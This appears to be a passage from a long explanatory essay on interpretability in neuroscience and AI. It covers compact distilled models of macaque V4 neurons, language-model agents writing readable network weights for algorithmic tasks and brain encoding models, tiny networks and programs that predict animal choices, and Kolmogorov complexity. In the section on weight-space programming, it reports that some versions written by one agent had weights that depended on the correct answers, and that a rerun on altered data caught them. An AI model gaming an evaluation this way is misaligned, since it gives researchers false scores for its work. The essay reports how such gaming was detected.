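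while a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂ are uncorrelated. Someone who looked for dimensions that one network can predict from the other would find exactly one, and it would mix all four features. A dimension can therefore be common to two networks, and might even match a brain, without corresponding to any single feature. The networks can also share features that no common dimension isolates.

### Shared information, features or computation?

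An SAE computes its sparse code from the raw activations, so the code cannot add information about the stimulus. Predicting a voxel's responses from the sparse code shows that the network contains information related to those responses, but regression on raw units had already shown that. If the sparse code predicts better than the raw units, it presents the information in a form that a weighted sum can use more easily.

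It is harder to tell whether the two systems share a feature. The token-count entries predict voxels in every person's language areas, but the brain does not divide text into Gemma's tokens. Token counts and brain responses are both connected with rare words. As with fur and shape, researchers would have to separate token count from rarity, for instance by using common words that Gemma splits.

None of these experiments tests whether a network and a brain share a computation. Lepori and colleagues point out that their method requires only a readable set of features that predict responses, whether or not those features affect what the language model does. A feature could therefore help predict a voxel even if the model didn't use it. Evidence of a shared computation would have to include how each system produces the feature and what it then does with it.

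Voxels are also too coarse to show which features individual neurons represent. Each contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why general features predict voxels best. Suppose every neuron responds weakly to a general property, with a variance of 1, and strongly to a specific property of its own, with a variance of 100. The general property then accounts for about 1% of the variance in each neuron's response. When 100,000 neurons are averaged, the specific parts largely cancel and their variance falls to 100/100,000, or 0.001, so the general property accounts for 99.9% of the variance in the voxel's response.

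The same averaging hides superposition in the brain, if there is any. A voxel with one neuron for faces and one for food has the same total response as a voxel with two neurons that each respond half as strongly to both. An SAE entry for faces would predict both voxels equally well, and only single-neuron recordings could show which arrangement the brain uses.

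## Can a model of a neuron be shrunk until it can be read?

With electrodes, researchers can record single neurons instead of voxels and train a network to predict one neuron's responses directly. If they can then shrink that network until a person can inspect all of it, they don't have to search a large network for parts that match the brain.

Neuroscientists already have readable models of neurons early in the visual pathway. The linear-nonlinear model works like a single unit of a network. Its weights form a filter, a small grid applied to the image, and a picture of the filter shows what the neuron responds to. The model accurately predicts the responses of neurons in the retina and V1, but it fails in V4 and IT, where neuroscientists have turned to networks with tens of millions of weights.

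Cowley, Stan and colleagues challenge the need for models of that size in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026). They trained a network with 60 million parameters to predict the responses of V4 neurons in macaques, then compressed it into models with 5,000 times fewer parameters and "comparable accuracy". These figures come from the *Nature* version. Their 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, describes the procedure and gives a score for each model.

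### A large model first

Three macaques kept their eyes on a dot while photographs appeared for a tenth of a second each. An array of 96 electrodes in each monkey's V4 recorded from about 50 neurons per session. The researchers trained the large model on 44 sessions, with about 78,000 different images, and kept four more for testing.

The large model has two stages. The first is the early and middle layers of ResNet50, a network trained to label photographs, with its weights kept fixed. The second is an ensemble of 25 smaller networks that start from different random weights. Each one predicts the V4 responses from ResNet50's activations, and the model outputs the average of their predictions. Each network fits some chance patterns in the training data as well as the real one. If the resulting errors were independent and had equal variance, averaging the 25 predictions would reduce that variance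 to 1/25 of its original value.

Before a session, the researchers also ran the ensemble on 500,000 photographs and picked those for which the 25 networks' predictions differed most, because the monkey's responses to them would be most informative. They also made "gaudy" images by setting every colour value in a photograph to its minimum or maximum. Training on these two kinds of image improved the predictions for ordinary photographs more than training on the same number of randomly chosen photographs.

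### Distillation and pruning

Cowley and colleagues first tried training a small network directly on the recordings. It had five layers of 100 filters, with about 136,000 weights in total, but a session supplied responses to only about 2,000 images. Many settings of the weights fit so few responses, and most of them predict new images badly. The network's noise-corrected score was 0.11.

Distillation overcame the shortage of data. The researchers ran the ensemble on 12 million photographs and trained the small network to reproduce its predictions for one neuron. That is too many photographs to show a monkey, since showing each one once, at five a second, would take four weeks without a break. The ensemble's predictions are also free of noise.

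The researchers then pruned the small network. They ran 5,000 photographs through it and ranked the filters in each layer by how much their outputs varied. Starting with the last layer, they deleted the least variable filters, keeping just enough to account for 90% of the variance in each layer's output. They then retrained the pruned network on the ensemble's predictions. They deleted whole filters because a filter with scattered gaps would be hard to interpret, and smoothed most filters during training for the same reason.

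This gave 219 compact models, one for each neuron in the test sessions. They have a median of 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the ensemble.

| Model | Parameters | Median noise-corrected score (2023 preprint) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 60 million | 0.60 |
| Compact models | about 12,000 each | 0.55 |
| ResNet50 with a linear fit | about 6 million | 0.45 |
| Small network trained directly on the recordings | about 136,000 | 0.11 |

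These neurons' responses therefore had a short description, but the researchers could not find it from the recordings alone and first had to find a longer one, the ensemble. The ensemble had learned from all the training sessions and from the photographs used to train ResNet50, so it could supply regularities that one neuron's data were too sparse to reveal.

Reza Abbasi-Asl and Bin Yu had already presented compressed convolutional models of V4 neurons at the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020). Cowley and colleagues cite studies including a 2018 one that Abbasi-Asl and Yu both worked on for the view that V4 neurons are a varied set of specialised detectors.

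### Tests on living neurons

Cowley and colleagues also used the compact models to choose or make images that should raise or lower particular neurons' responses, and showed these images to two of the monkeys in later sessions. The electrodes might have picked up different neurons by then, so the researchers first paired each neuron with the compact model that best predicted its responses to other images.

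They made some of the images from scratch. Starting with random noise x, they repeatedly changed every pixel in the direction that raised the model's output f:

x → x + η∇f(x),

where η sets the size of the step. They made adversarial images in the same way, but started from a photograph and stopped once the pixels had changed by an average of 4% of their range. The altered photographs looked much like the originals.

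| Image shown to the monkey | Compared with | Change in the neurons' mean response |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 500,000 photographs, according to the model | Random photographs | +137% |
| Image made from noise to maximise the model's output | Random photographs | +153% |
| Photograph altered slightly to raise the output | The original | +84% |
| Photograph altered slightly to lower the output | The original | −33% |
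| Photograph blurred where the model is most sensitive | The original | −46% |
| Photograph blurred in random places | The original | −4% |

The adversarial images are the most convincing of these tests because a photograph can be changed by 4% in countless ways, and the models identified one change that raised the response and one that lowered it. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* also reports that images predicted to drive particular neurons hardest made those neurons fire more than 98% of random pictures did.

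The models identified what the neurons prefer, but they were much less accurate about how strongly the neurons respond to artificial images, which were unlike any photograph. They predicted that images made from noise would drive the neurons harder than the best photographs, by an average of 112 spikes per second, but the neurons responded about equally to both. For the artificial images, guessing the average response would have been far more accurate than the models' predictions.

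### Shared filters and separate readouts

Networks that recognise objects usually have more filters in later layers than in early ones. The compact models instead have about 50 filters in each of the first three layers and only five to ten in each of the last two. Cowley and colleagues call this drop after the third layer the consolidation step. It occurs at the same point in almost all the models, and it remained when the researchers pruned the layers in the opposite order.

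The early layers of different models also respond to photographs in similar ways, but their final outputs have little in common, with an average squared correlation of 0.11 between two models. To find out how much the neurons could share, the researchers trained a single network to predict all 219 of them from the same early filters. With ten filters in each of the first three layers, it predicted the neurons better than ResNet50 did. Its accuracy began to level off at about 50 filters per layer. Random filters did worse, so the choice of filters matters.

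If V4 works the same way, a neuron that detects dots and one that detects curves may receive signals from the same neurons in V1 and V2 and differ only in how they combine those signals. Researchers could test this by tracing the connections. The models alone are weaker evidence than they may seem, because all 219 learned from the same ensemble, which took its input from one ResNet50. This shared training may explain some of the resemblance between their early layers.

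### How the dot detector works

Cowley and colleagues studied one model closely because the images it responded to most strongly were full of dots. They tested it with artificial images, varying the size, number and position of the dots. It responded most to three or four small dots on the right of the image.

One might expect a dot detector to contain a filter shaped like a dot, with positive weights in the middle and negative weights around them. This model has no such filter. To find where its preference for small dots arises, the researchers removed one filter at a time and calculated

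change = Σ(r′ₛ − rₛ)² / Σrₛ².

rₛ is the intact model's response to a dot of size s, and r′ₛ is its response without the filter. Both are measured relative to their own averages over all sizes. The result is 0 if the preference for certain sizes stays the same, and 1 if the response no longer depends on size.

Removing one fourth-layer filter gave a result of nearly 1. No third-layer filter mattered as much on its own, which suggested that several worked together. The researchers therefore removed third-layer filters one at a time, each time choosing the one that mattered least. The model still responded most strongly to small dots with 40 of the 54 filters removed. Among the last 12, six carried out a simple computation, and the others seemed redundant or had weaker effects.

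Four of these six filters each respond to a different curved corner of the dot. The other two respond to long edges, with a negative sign. The model adds up the filters' outputs at each place in the image, sets negative totals to zero, and passes the result to the fourth layer.

| Dot | Four corner filters | Two edge filters | Response of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Weak | Weak inhibition | Weak |
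| Small | Strong, and they overlap | Weak inhibition | Strong |
| Large | Strong, but far apart | Strong inhibition | Weak |

To see why the overlap matters, suppose each corner filter adds 1 at the place where it finds its corner, and only the part of a total above 2 gets through to the next layer. The corners of a small dot are so close together that all four filters add to the same place. The total there is 4, so 2 gets through. A large dot produces a 1 in four separate places, so nothing gets through. Its long edges also trigger the two inhibitory filters, which lower the totals further.

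The preference for several dots comes largely from the fourth-layer filter. Its strongest weights lie around its rim, which favours dots that are some distance apart.

Someone who has followed these steps can predict, without running the model, which dot sizes it will respond to. The steps are a hypothesis about how the real neuron works. Cowley and colleagues confirmed that V4 contains neurons that prefer dots, and they predict that these neurons are excited by corner detectors and inhibited by detectors of large edges. To test that prediction, experimenters would have to trace or disturb those connections.

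Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, give indirect support for the inhibitory half of this account. They also trained networks to predict the responses of neurons in macaque V1 and V4, but looked for the images that suppress each neuron as well as those that excite it. Many of the neurons fire at a moderate rate even when the screen is grey. One visual feature raises that rate, and a different one lowers it. Between these extremes, the response varied roughly in proportion to an image's similarity to one feature or the other. Two pictures and a scale between them therefore give a rough description of such a neuron. This description is far shorter than a compact model, but it doesn't show how the neuron computes its response.

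### V1 and IT

The *Nature* paper also reports strong compression in V1 and IT. According to ScienceBlog, the models needed as few as five shared filters for V1, about ten for V4 and sixty for IT. In the preprint, the shared V4 network overtook ResNet50 at ten filters per layer, and its accuracy kept improving up to about 50. If the researchers counted the same way for V1 and IT, five and sixty filters are also just enough to reach a modest standard.

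The descriptions grow faster than the number of filters. In the preprint's design, a typical layer with k filters has 25k weights in the filters and k² weights that mix their outputs, which comes to 150 weights for five filters, 350 for ten and 5,100 for sixty. If the IT models have the same design, one of their sixty-filter layers has 34 times as many weights as a five-filter layer for V1. A longer description is to be expected for an area that responds to whole objects, but 5,100 weights is still a small number.

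### The retina

In 2019 Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues went further with a three-layer network trained to predict how ganglion cells in the salamander retina respond to natural scenes. For each stimulus, such as an object that suddenly reverses direction, they calculated how much each type of internal unit contributed to the response and kept only the most important types. The small circuits that remained agreed with mechanisms physiologists had already proposed. The method also produced a new hypothesis to explain the burst of activity that follows when a regular series of flashes stops.

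In 2023 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the internal units of such networks with interneurons, the cells between the eye's light receptors and its ganglion cells. The networks had learned only from ganglion cell responses, yet their units correlated strongly with interneurons recorded in separate experiments. This is evidence that a network can reproduce some of the retina's intermediate steps as well as its output.

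The compact models of V4 don't yet have evidence of this kind. Their early filters resemble the edge detectors of V1, but no one has yet matched particular filters to recorded neurons in V1 or V2. V4 is also several stages further from the eye, so a model has more ways to produce the right response through computations that differ from the brain's. However, a compact model covers a neuron's responses to photographs in general, while each of Tanaka's circuits explains the response to one kind of stimulus.

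### One neuron or a whole area?

Each compact model has about one five-hundredth as many parameters as ResNet50, but ResNet50 supplies features for every neuron at once. Separate compact models for 500 neurons would together have about as many parameters as ResNet50. V4 has far more than 500 neurons, so modeling the whole area this way would take more parameters than ResNet50 has.

The network with shared filters is a better answer to this objection. According to the layer sizes in the preprint, a version with 50 filters in each shared layer has about 30,000 weights shared by all the neurons, plus 884 for each neuron. That makes about 224,000 weights for 219 neurons, less than a tenth of the 2.6 million in the separate models. Of each neuron's 884 weights, 784 specify which parts of the image matter and 100 how to combine the features. V4 might then resemble the telephone directory, with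 a fairly short mechanism and a long table with one entry per neuron.

But this network predicts only the neurons recorded by three small arrays. A larger sample might need many more shared filters, and ScienceBlog calls extending the network to millions of cells an open question. The models also separately predict each neuron's average response to a still image, so they leave out how neurons influence one another and how later areas use their signals.

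Lillicrap and Kording's argument concerns whole systems that recognise thousands of kinds of object, so this result does not refute it. A V4 neuron may respond to the curve of a balloon, and a small model may predict that response, but neither is enough to identify the object as a balloon. The knowledge that resists compression could be in later areas, or in the pattern of connections between millions of neurons that are each simple to describe.

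Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, argue more broadly against studying parts in isolation. They say that behaviour arises from continuous interaction between neural circuits, the body and the surroundings, and that no isolated subsystem predicts it. They still consider data from one subsystem useful for constraining a model of the whole animal.

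### Small, but not self-explanatory

A model with 12,000 parameters is small enough to attach to an email, as Benjamin Cowley points out in Michigan Public's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026). Its parameters would fill about 30 pages if written with three digits each, but nobody could tell from reading them that the neuron responds strongly to dots.

To understand the dot detector, the researchers had to remove filters, measure the effects and trace the signals. Even then, they mainly explained its preferences for the size and number of dots. Most of the 54 filters in its third layer play little part in the preference for size, and the researchers suggest that some screen out background textures or other unwanted features. They chose this model because its preference was easy to recognise. Other models among the 219 respond to textures or to mixtures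 of features that are harder to name, and may not reduce to six filters and a sum.

A compact model is still easier to study, because all its filters fit into one diagram and a researcher can test the effect of removing each one. Testing the ensemble's 150,000 filters this way would take about 900 times as long, and a person could not keep track of the results.

### What the models leave out

A score of 0.55 means the median compact model fails to explain 45% of the repeatable variance in its neuron's responses, compared with 40% for the ensemble. If the unexplained variance reflects the more complex part of the neurons' behavior, the compact models' success is weak evidence of how complex the neurons are. A shortage of data probably accounts for some of the unexplained variance, since the ensemble improved as the researchers added training sessions, but nobody knows how much.

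Karantzas and colleagues had similar trouble with V4. They kept only neurons whose predicted and average recorded responses had a correlation above 0.4, a lenient standard. In V1, 98% of neurons passed, but in V4 only 52% did. They suggest that V4 neurons respond to more complex features, and that their models lacked information about the surroundings of each image and the images shown before it.

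The scores also depend on which laboratory recorded the neurons. When Cowley and colleagues predicted V4 recordings from another laboratory, the ensemble's lead over ResNet50 almost vanished, with scores of 0.62 and 0.60. Their own test sessions used the same implanted electrodes as the training sessions and probably included some of the same neurons, which may explain part of the ensemble's larger lead there. The ensemble may also need recordings from more animals before it can predict unfamiliar neurons better than ResNet50.

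Compact models inherit these limits from the ensemble that trained them. They also cover only still images shown briefly. Pecchia reports in *Small Models, Big Insights into Vision* that the team is extending the models to video.

### The case against large models

Matthew Smith, who co-authored the study, told Pecchia that "we don't need massive, complicated networks to understand what individual neurons are doing". The claim holds up against most of the objections if it is limited to individual neurons. The ensemble's 60 million parameters were useful during training, but afterwards the compact models predicted nearly as well without them. The ensemble's size therefore reflects how hard it was to learn from limited data more than how complex the neurons' predictable responses are.

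Description length supports this conclusion. At 8 bits per parameter, the ensemble takes 480 million bits and the 219 compact models take about 21 million. In return for its extra length, the ensemble leaves smaller errors to correct. If the repeatable part of the responses is normally distributed, the difference between missing 45% and missing 40% of the variance is worth

½ log₂(0.45/0.40) ≈ 0.085 bits

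per response, or about 19 bits per image for all 219 neurons. The ensemble would give the shorter total only after some 25 million images.

A compact model is a short version of the ensemble, or of the responses the neuron would give to hundreds of thousands of images, but not of the recordings themselves. A neuron's responses to 1,000 test images take 8,000 bits at 8 bits each, while its compact model takes 96,000.

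Large models may remain necessary as teachers. Park and colleagues recommend using black-box models to inform interpretable ones, while still looking to the interpretable models for explanations. Models smaller than those of Cowley and colleagues may also exist. The team used only simple convolutional layers, and they suggest building in operations that physiologists have observed in the cortex, such as divisive normalisation, in which the activity of neighbouring neurons scales down a neuron's response. If V4 relies on such an operation, a model could include it as a single step instead of using a set of filters to imitate it.

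## Can readable models be written instead of trained?

Training had set the weights of Cowley and colleagues' dot detector, so they had to take it apart to find out how it worked. Someone who understood vision well enough could write the weights directly, as Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts did in 1943 for small networks that computed logical functions. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged that someone might still invent an intermediate language for writing much larger ones. A capable network written in such a language would be strong evidence of understanding, because its writer would have to know what each part was for.

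The closest attempts so far use language models to write the models. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, only the printed weights of a small network and asked it what the network did or how to repair it. They also asked it to write the weights of new networks. They reported success at all three tasks, which they called weight-space programming. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), Mehta, Singh and colleagues added the requirement that a person be able to understand every change.

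In their method, an AI agent (a language model that can write and run code) receives a task, a starting file and a scoring program that it may not edit. It writes a network's weights in code, then repeatedly checks the score and revises the code. It may not train anything. Its instructions are to write weights with a structure that people can understand, and to be wary of small improvements that add "ugly complexity".

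A second language model checked each version for broken rules. The researchers also reran the code on altered task data, since weights that come from general knowledge should stay the same and fitted weights should change. This rerun showed that 50 of about 1,340 versions by Claude Sonnet 5.5 had weights that depended on the correct answers. It found no such versions by the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, although 31 of that model's versions could not be checked.

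### Transformers with 166 parameters

The agents first wrote small transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplying five-digit numbers, sorting digits and finding a number's smallest prime factor. Opus 5.5 did two runs of each task, and all 26 runs produced a network that answered 2,000 hidden examples correctly. It usually had an accurate network within the first tenth of its attempts in a run and spent the rest making the network smaller. For Opus 5.5, the smallest network in each run that got all 200 visible examples right had a median of 166 parameters, compared with 41,600 for Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest model.

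The agents mostly translated textbook algorithms into weights. For the greatest common divisor of two numbers, one network uses a version of Euclid's algorithm. Any number that divides both A and B also divides their difference, so the network can keep replacing the pair (A, B) with

(|A − B|, min(A, B))

without changing the answer. Starting from 84 and 36, the pairs are (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12), (0, 12) and (12, 0), and the answer is 12. Three units are enough for each step. For example, they could compute

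r₁ = max(0, A − B), r₂ = max(0, B − A), r₃ = max(0, A),

after which the new A is r₁ + r₂ and the new B is r₃ − r₁. The network repeats its block of three units 1,000 times. The numbers 999 and 1 need all 1,000 steps, and no pair of numbers below 1,000 needs more. A reader can therefore predict that the network would fail on 5,000 and 1, even if its input had room for them.

Opus 5.5 also wrote a more compact network for this task, but it is harder to follow. Instead of subtracting B once, it replaces A with its distance from the nearest multiple of 64B, then of 16B, 4B and B. Starting from 100 and 1, this gives 28, 4, 0 and 0, so four steps replace 100 subtractions. The network for multiplication uses an even less obvious trick. It gives one dummy entry in its attention so much weight, on a scale of about 10¹⁷, that the others barely affect the total, which lets attention multiply instead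 of averaging. This network fails if the computer stores numbers in 32 bits rather than 64.

The agents did less well on four language tasks, which have no known algorithm. One task is to sort questions by the kind of answer they need. Opus 5.5's best network for this task checks for about 400 keyword patterns. For example, "who" at the start of a question suggests a person, and "where" suggests a place. Opus 5.5's networks got 87% of hidden questions right. Another network judges whether a film review is positive by checking for 1,515 patterns and reversing positive evidence that follows a word such as "not". The networks recognised paraphrases less accurately than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

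The networks for language had about 190,000 parameters, a thousand times as many as the networks for algorithms. Their mechanism is short, but it uses a long list of words.

### Rebuilding a model from 200 words

To test whether the written models were readable, Mehta and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to describe each one in at most 200 words. A fresh session then rebuilt the model from the description and the task alone. Control sessions received only the task.

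On the algorithmic tasks, the rebuilt networks and the controls were all perfectly accurate, so accuracy doesn't help in judging the descriptions. But the rebuilt networks were much smaller, typically with 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times as many for the controls. On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks also behaved more like the originals on individual examples, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.51 for the controls. The descriptions therefore conveyed how the originals worked as well as what they were for.

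The descriptions were not always shorter than the originals. At 32 bits each, 166 parameters take up about 5,300 bits, while 200 words of plain text take up nearly 10,000. The words are useful because they explain what the parameters do. They can also be brief because they rely on what the reader already knows. A description can mention Euclid's algorithm without explaining it, and the knowledge needed to understand it doesn't count toward the 200-word limit.

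In all of these tests a language model read the descriptions, so the tests don't show that a person could have done the same. For example, the description of a model that predicts the brain's responses to sound includes the phrase "8-harmonic log-comb pitch salience", which few people could build anything from.

A model can also pass without containing anything worth understanding. The first model in the search for visual features combined the pixels with random weights, and both rebuilds matched its score exactly.

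### A written model of the visual cortex

The agent builds an encoding model by writing code that turns a photograph into a list of features. A fixed program then fits a ridge regression from the features to each voxel's responses, and the agent sees only how well the predictions correlate with the recordings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon repeated this for 600 rounds, using scans of five people.

Most of the improvement came in the first nine rounds, when the agent wrote a standard model of V1. The model applies Gabor filters, which are striped patches that respond to edges of a particular angle and size, and then divisive normalisation. The final program has 865 lines and performs 14 computations. One classifies the shading around each point as a pit, valley, saddle, ridge or bump. A second measures how sharply contours bend, and a third records which features occur together.

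Mehta and colleagues tested the finished program on four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which they had not used in the search. It reached a correlation of 0.443 in early visual areas, about the same as AlexNet and higher than the best classical model's 0.400. It did less well in the ventral areas, which lie later in the visual pathway and include regions that respond to faces and scenes.

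| Model | Source of its features | Correlation in ventral areas |
|---|---|---|
| Best single classical model | Formulas by vision scientists | 0.256 |
| Seven classical models combined | Formulas by vision scientists | 0.283 |
| Written model | Code by the agent | 0.317 |
| AlexNet | Training on labelled photographs | 0.391 |

The written model closes 45% of the gap between the best classical model and AlexNet. It closes 31% of the gap between the seven models combined and AlexNet, which is a fairer comparison because the written model also combines many computations. AlexNet is also a modest benchmark, because its accuracy is below the level at which, according to Linsley and colleagues, networks stop improving as models of the visual cortex.

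The last step, a regression, is still trained. It fits 9,996 weights for every voxel, so the mapping from the readable features to the brain is long. Overlap between the computations makes this mapping harder to interpret. By one measure, average local shading supplies 38% of the prediction in V1, but when the researchers removed it and refitted the regression, the explained variance fell by only 1.5% because other computations could take its place. Between 88% and 96% of the explained variance did not depend on any single computation. The clearest exception was the record of which features occur together, which uniquely accounted for 4.9% in a region that responds to faces and none in V1.

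Rebuilding this program from a description was only partly successful. The rebuilt versions scored 0.451 on the original five people, against 0.488 for the program itself. Gabor filters with divisive normalisation score 0.430 on their own, so the rebuilt versions recovered only 37% of the program's gain over that baseline. They also resembled one another more than they resembled the original. Much of the later improvement evidently lies in details that a 200-word description can't convey.

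A model can also predict a region's responses without doing what people think the region does. None of the 14 computations recognises a face. When the researchers generated an image to maximise the predicted response of the face region, they got a skin-coloured blob in the middle.

### An artefact at the edges of the scan

Readable features helped the researchers discover a fault in a set of brain scans of people listening to stories. The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote features of the words to predict one person's responses. Its score rose slowly to 0.067, then jumped to 0.104 in a single step. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, scored 0.079. The features added in that step encoded only how far into the story each word came, and nothing about its meaning.

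The recorded response, averaged over the whole brain, started unusually high and ended unusually low regardless of the story. Position features fitted to half of the scans predicted this average curve in the other half with a correlation of 0.97. On ten hidden stories, leaving out the first and last minute of each scan lowered the new model's score from 0.043 to 0.023, below the 0.030 of the version before the jump. GPT-2 XL's score hardly changed.

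Researchers already knew about part of this problem, and some left out the first 100 seconds of each test story. Mehta and colleagues recommend trimming about 80 seconds from both ends of each story, in the training data as well as the test data. An opaque model that could track position might have scored higher for the same reason, and researchers could have mistaken the higher score for a better account of language.

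With the edges removed, a new search produced a model that sorts words into 43 categories, such as animals and perception. It scored 0.085, against 0.083 for GPT-2 XL. The agent ran 3,949 rounds on the same three stories used for these scores, so selection may explain part of the small lead. The model also did worse than GPT-2 XL in auditory cortex and in areas associated with speech.

### Sound

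The third set of brain data was recorded over seven days from electrodes on and inside a hospital patient's brain, along with the sound in the room. After 902 rounds, the features written by the agent predicted the activity at 166 electrodes with an average correlation of 0.065. Whisper, a speech recognition network from OpenAI, reached 0.070, and the two together reached 0.075. Of the variance that the combined model explained, 6% was unique to the written features, 25% was unique to Whisper, and 69% was shared. The written features therefore captured some useful information that Whisper missed, though both models left nearly all of the activity unexplained.

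Whisper also did better in five more patients. The features from early rounds worked for them too, but changes after round 170 raised the first patient's score by 0.004 and made almost no difference to theirs. An agent that keeps whatever raises a score is fitting the data, even if it never runs a training procedure. This seems to have done little harm in vision, where the features the agent produced using only three people's scans still beat the classical models on two other people.

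### Features as answers to questions

Writing features as questions also makes them readable. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a large language model answers yes/no questions about passages of text, such as whether a passage mentions a place. Each answer becomes one feature in a model that predicts voxel responses. Researchers choose the questions instead of training the features. With very few questions, the method predicted brain scans significantly better than an established readable model.

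A question can capture things that a list of words cannot, such as whether a speaker is being sarcastic. But the language model that answers it is opaque, so a full description of how the features arise would have to include the model's weights. The 43 word categories avoid this problem, because anyone can look up how the program classifies a word. Still, people can usually answer the questions themselves, so they know what such a feature means even if they can't say how the language model computes it. That may be enough for a neuroscientist to state what a voxel responds to.

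### Programs that predict choices

Behaviour is an easier test, because a few numbers may be enough to describe what an animal remembers. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options whose chances of reward change without warning. Psychologists write short models of how the animal learns, usually with two to ten parameters.

Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of one to four units to predict such choices. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so it can carry a memory from one choice to the next. These networks predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice better than over 30 classical models. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, but people can understand it without reading them. With one unit, its whole memory amounts to a single number,

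L = log(P(first option) / P(second option)).

After each choice, L changes by an amount that depends only on its current value, the option chosen and whether a reward followed. There are two options, each either rewarded or not, so four curves on one graph describe everything the network does.

The curves for one monkey showed that L moved towards zero, or indifference, after choices that brought no reward. An ideal reasoner in this experiment would instead have treated a missing reward as evidence for the other option. A two-unit network revealed a rule that the classical models had missed: after an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifts towards the value of the other option. For example, if the monkey values its chosen option at 0.8 and the other at 0.4, the first value drifts towards 0.4 and not towards zero. When the researchers took this rule from the trained network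 and added it to a classical model, that model predicted the choices nearly as well as the network did.

The method needs a lot of data. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices per animal to outperform classical models, although in one experiment distillation from a network trained on many animals reduced this to 350. Modeling people's choices in more complex experiments required 5 to 20 units, too many to show on one graph.

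Other researchers had language models write the programs. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used a search in which a language model repeatedly modified the programs that scored best. The resulting programs beat the best handmade models for three species. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, report that programs from such early searches still predicted choices less well than neural networks. Their own programs, found with a stronger search, matched or beat the networks on four of five datasets.

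But the most accurate programs were too long and repetitive to understand. By a standard estimate, they would take a programmer about 13 times as much effort as the handmade models. The researchers ran a second search for simpler programs that kept most of the accuracy. The simplest took about half as much effort as the handmade models, fitted on a page and usually still predicted choices better. The researchers often could not fully understand the more accurate of the simplified programs.

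The readable programs also led to a discovery about how people respond to past rewards. In a game with four options, programs fitted to people's choices replaced the value of the chosen option with its latest reward, while the values of the other options drifted towards the average recent reward. If people choose this way, a high reward should make them repeat the choice on the next turn, but high rewards further back should make them more likely to switch. Standard learning models predict the opposite for older rewards. Kasenberg and colleagues checked the data and found the pattern the programs predicted.

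### Unwritable, or not yet written?

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their agents did not invent new principles. The agents combined operations that scientists already knew, in one or two stages, whereas trained vision networks have many layers. Nobody knows how to write a deep hierarchy of features without training, and the researchers think this is probably why their models trail in the ventral areas, in difficult language tasks and in speech. If so, the gap between 0.317 and 0.391 reflects the limits of what the agent could write and doesn't establish a limit for written models in general. The agent was also restricted to fewer than 10,000 features and 100,000 parameters.

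Work on game-playing networks supports this view of the agents' abilities. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that language models could write a strategy as ordinary code before they could write it as weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports that models given the rules of an unpublished game could write networks that played new levels. These networks did better than the same networks trained on the levels the models had seen, because the rules contained information that those levels did not. The paper suggests that the model first works out a program and then expresses it in weights. It proposes natural images as a test, since nobody has exact rules for recognising what is in a photograph. The visual cortex results fit this idea, since the agent did well where textbooks describe the computations and worse elsewhere.

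The size of a written model is likewise only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. For the same algorithmic tasks, Haiku wrote networks about 600 times as large as Opus's. Cowley and colleagues' compact models are another example of short descriptions that nobody knew how to write.

None of this shows that readable code can close the rest of the gap. The programs that predicted choices as well as neural networks became unreadable in doing so, and those experiments involved a handful of options, not thousands of kinds of object. If the ventral areas store a lot of detail about particular objects, a written model that matched AlexNet might need a table as long as AlexNet's weights, and its better score would not make it easier to understand.

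Mehta and colleagues suggest using written networks to approximate trained ones, which would help tell these possibilities apart. With AlexNet as the target, researchers could see which of its features an agent manages to reproduce in readable code, and how quickly the code grows as more features are added.

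## Are there limits of principle?

Suppose an agent tried to rewrite AlexNet as readable code and the code never stopped growing. Perhaps no short program for AlexNet exists, or perhaps the agent failed to find it. The attempt alone would not reveal which. Mathematicians have a measure of what the agent is looking for. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is

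K(x) = length of the shortest program that prints x and stops.

The choice of programming language makes little difference when x is long. A Python program will run in any other language if you add a Python interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on x.

A network's weights are also a string. At 32 bits each, AlexNet's 60 million weights take up about 1.9 billion bits. Trained weights can have a description much shorter than themselves, even though hardly any string does, because training does not make all strings equally likely. As with AlphaGo Zero, a few kilobytes of training code would regenerate all 7.3 million bits of the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113.

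The exact weights also contain information that nobody needs. One can reorder the 512 units in that network's MLP, together with their connections, without changing any output. There are 512! possible orders, so the file uses

log₂ 512! ≈ 3,875 bits

to record an order that makes no difference. A description of what the network computes can leave this out.

### Why nobody can rule out a short description

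No program can find the shortest description of every string, and the proof is short. Suppose a 100,000-bit program could calculate K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, for any string x. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose K(x) exceeds a million bits. The extended program would still be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program of that length can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist.

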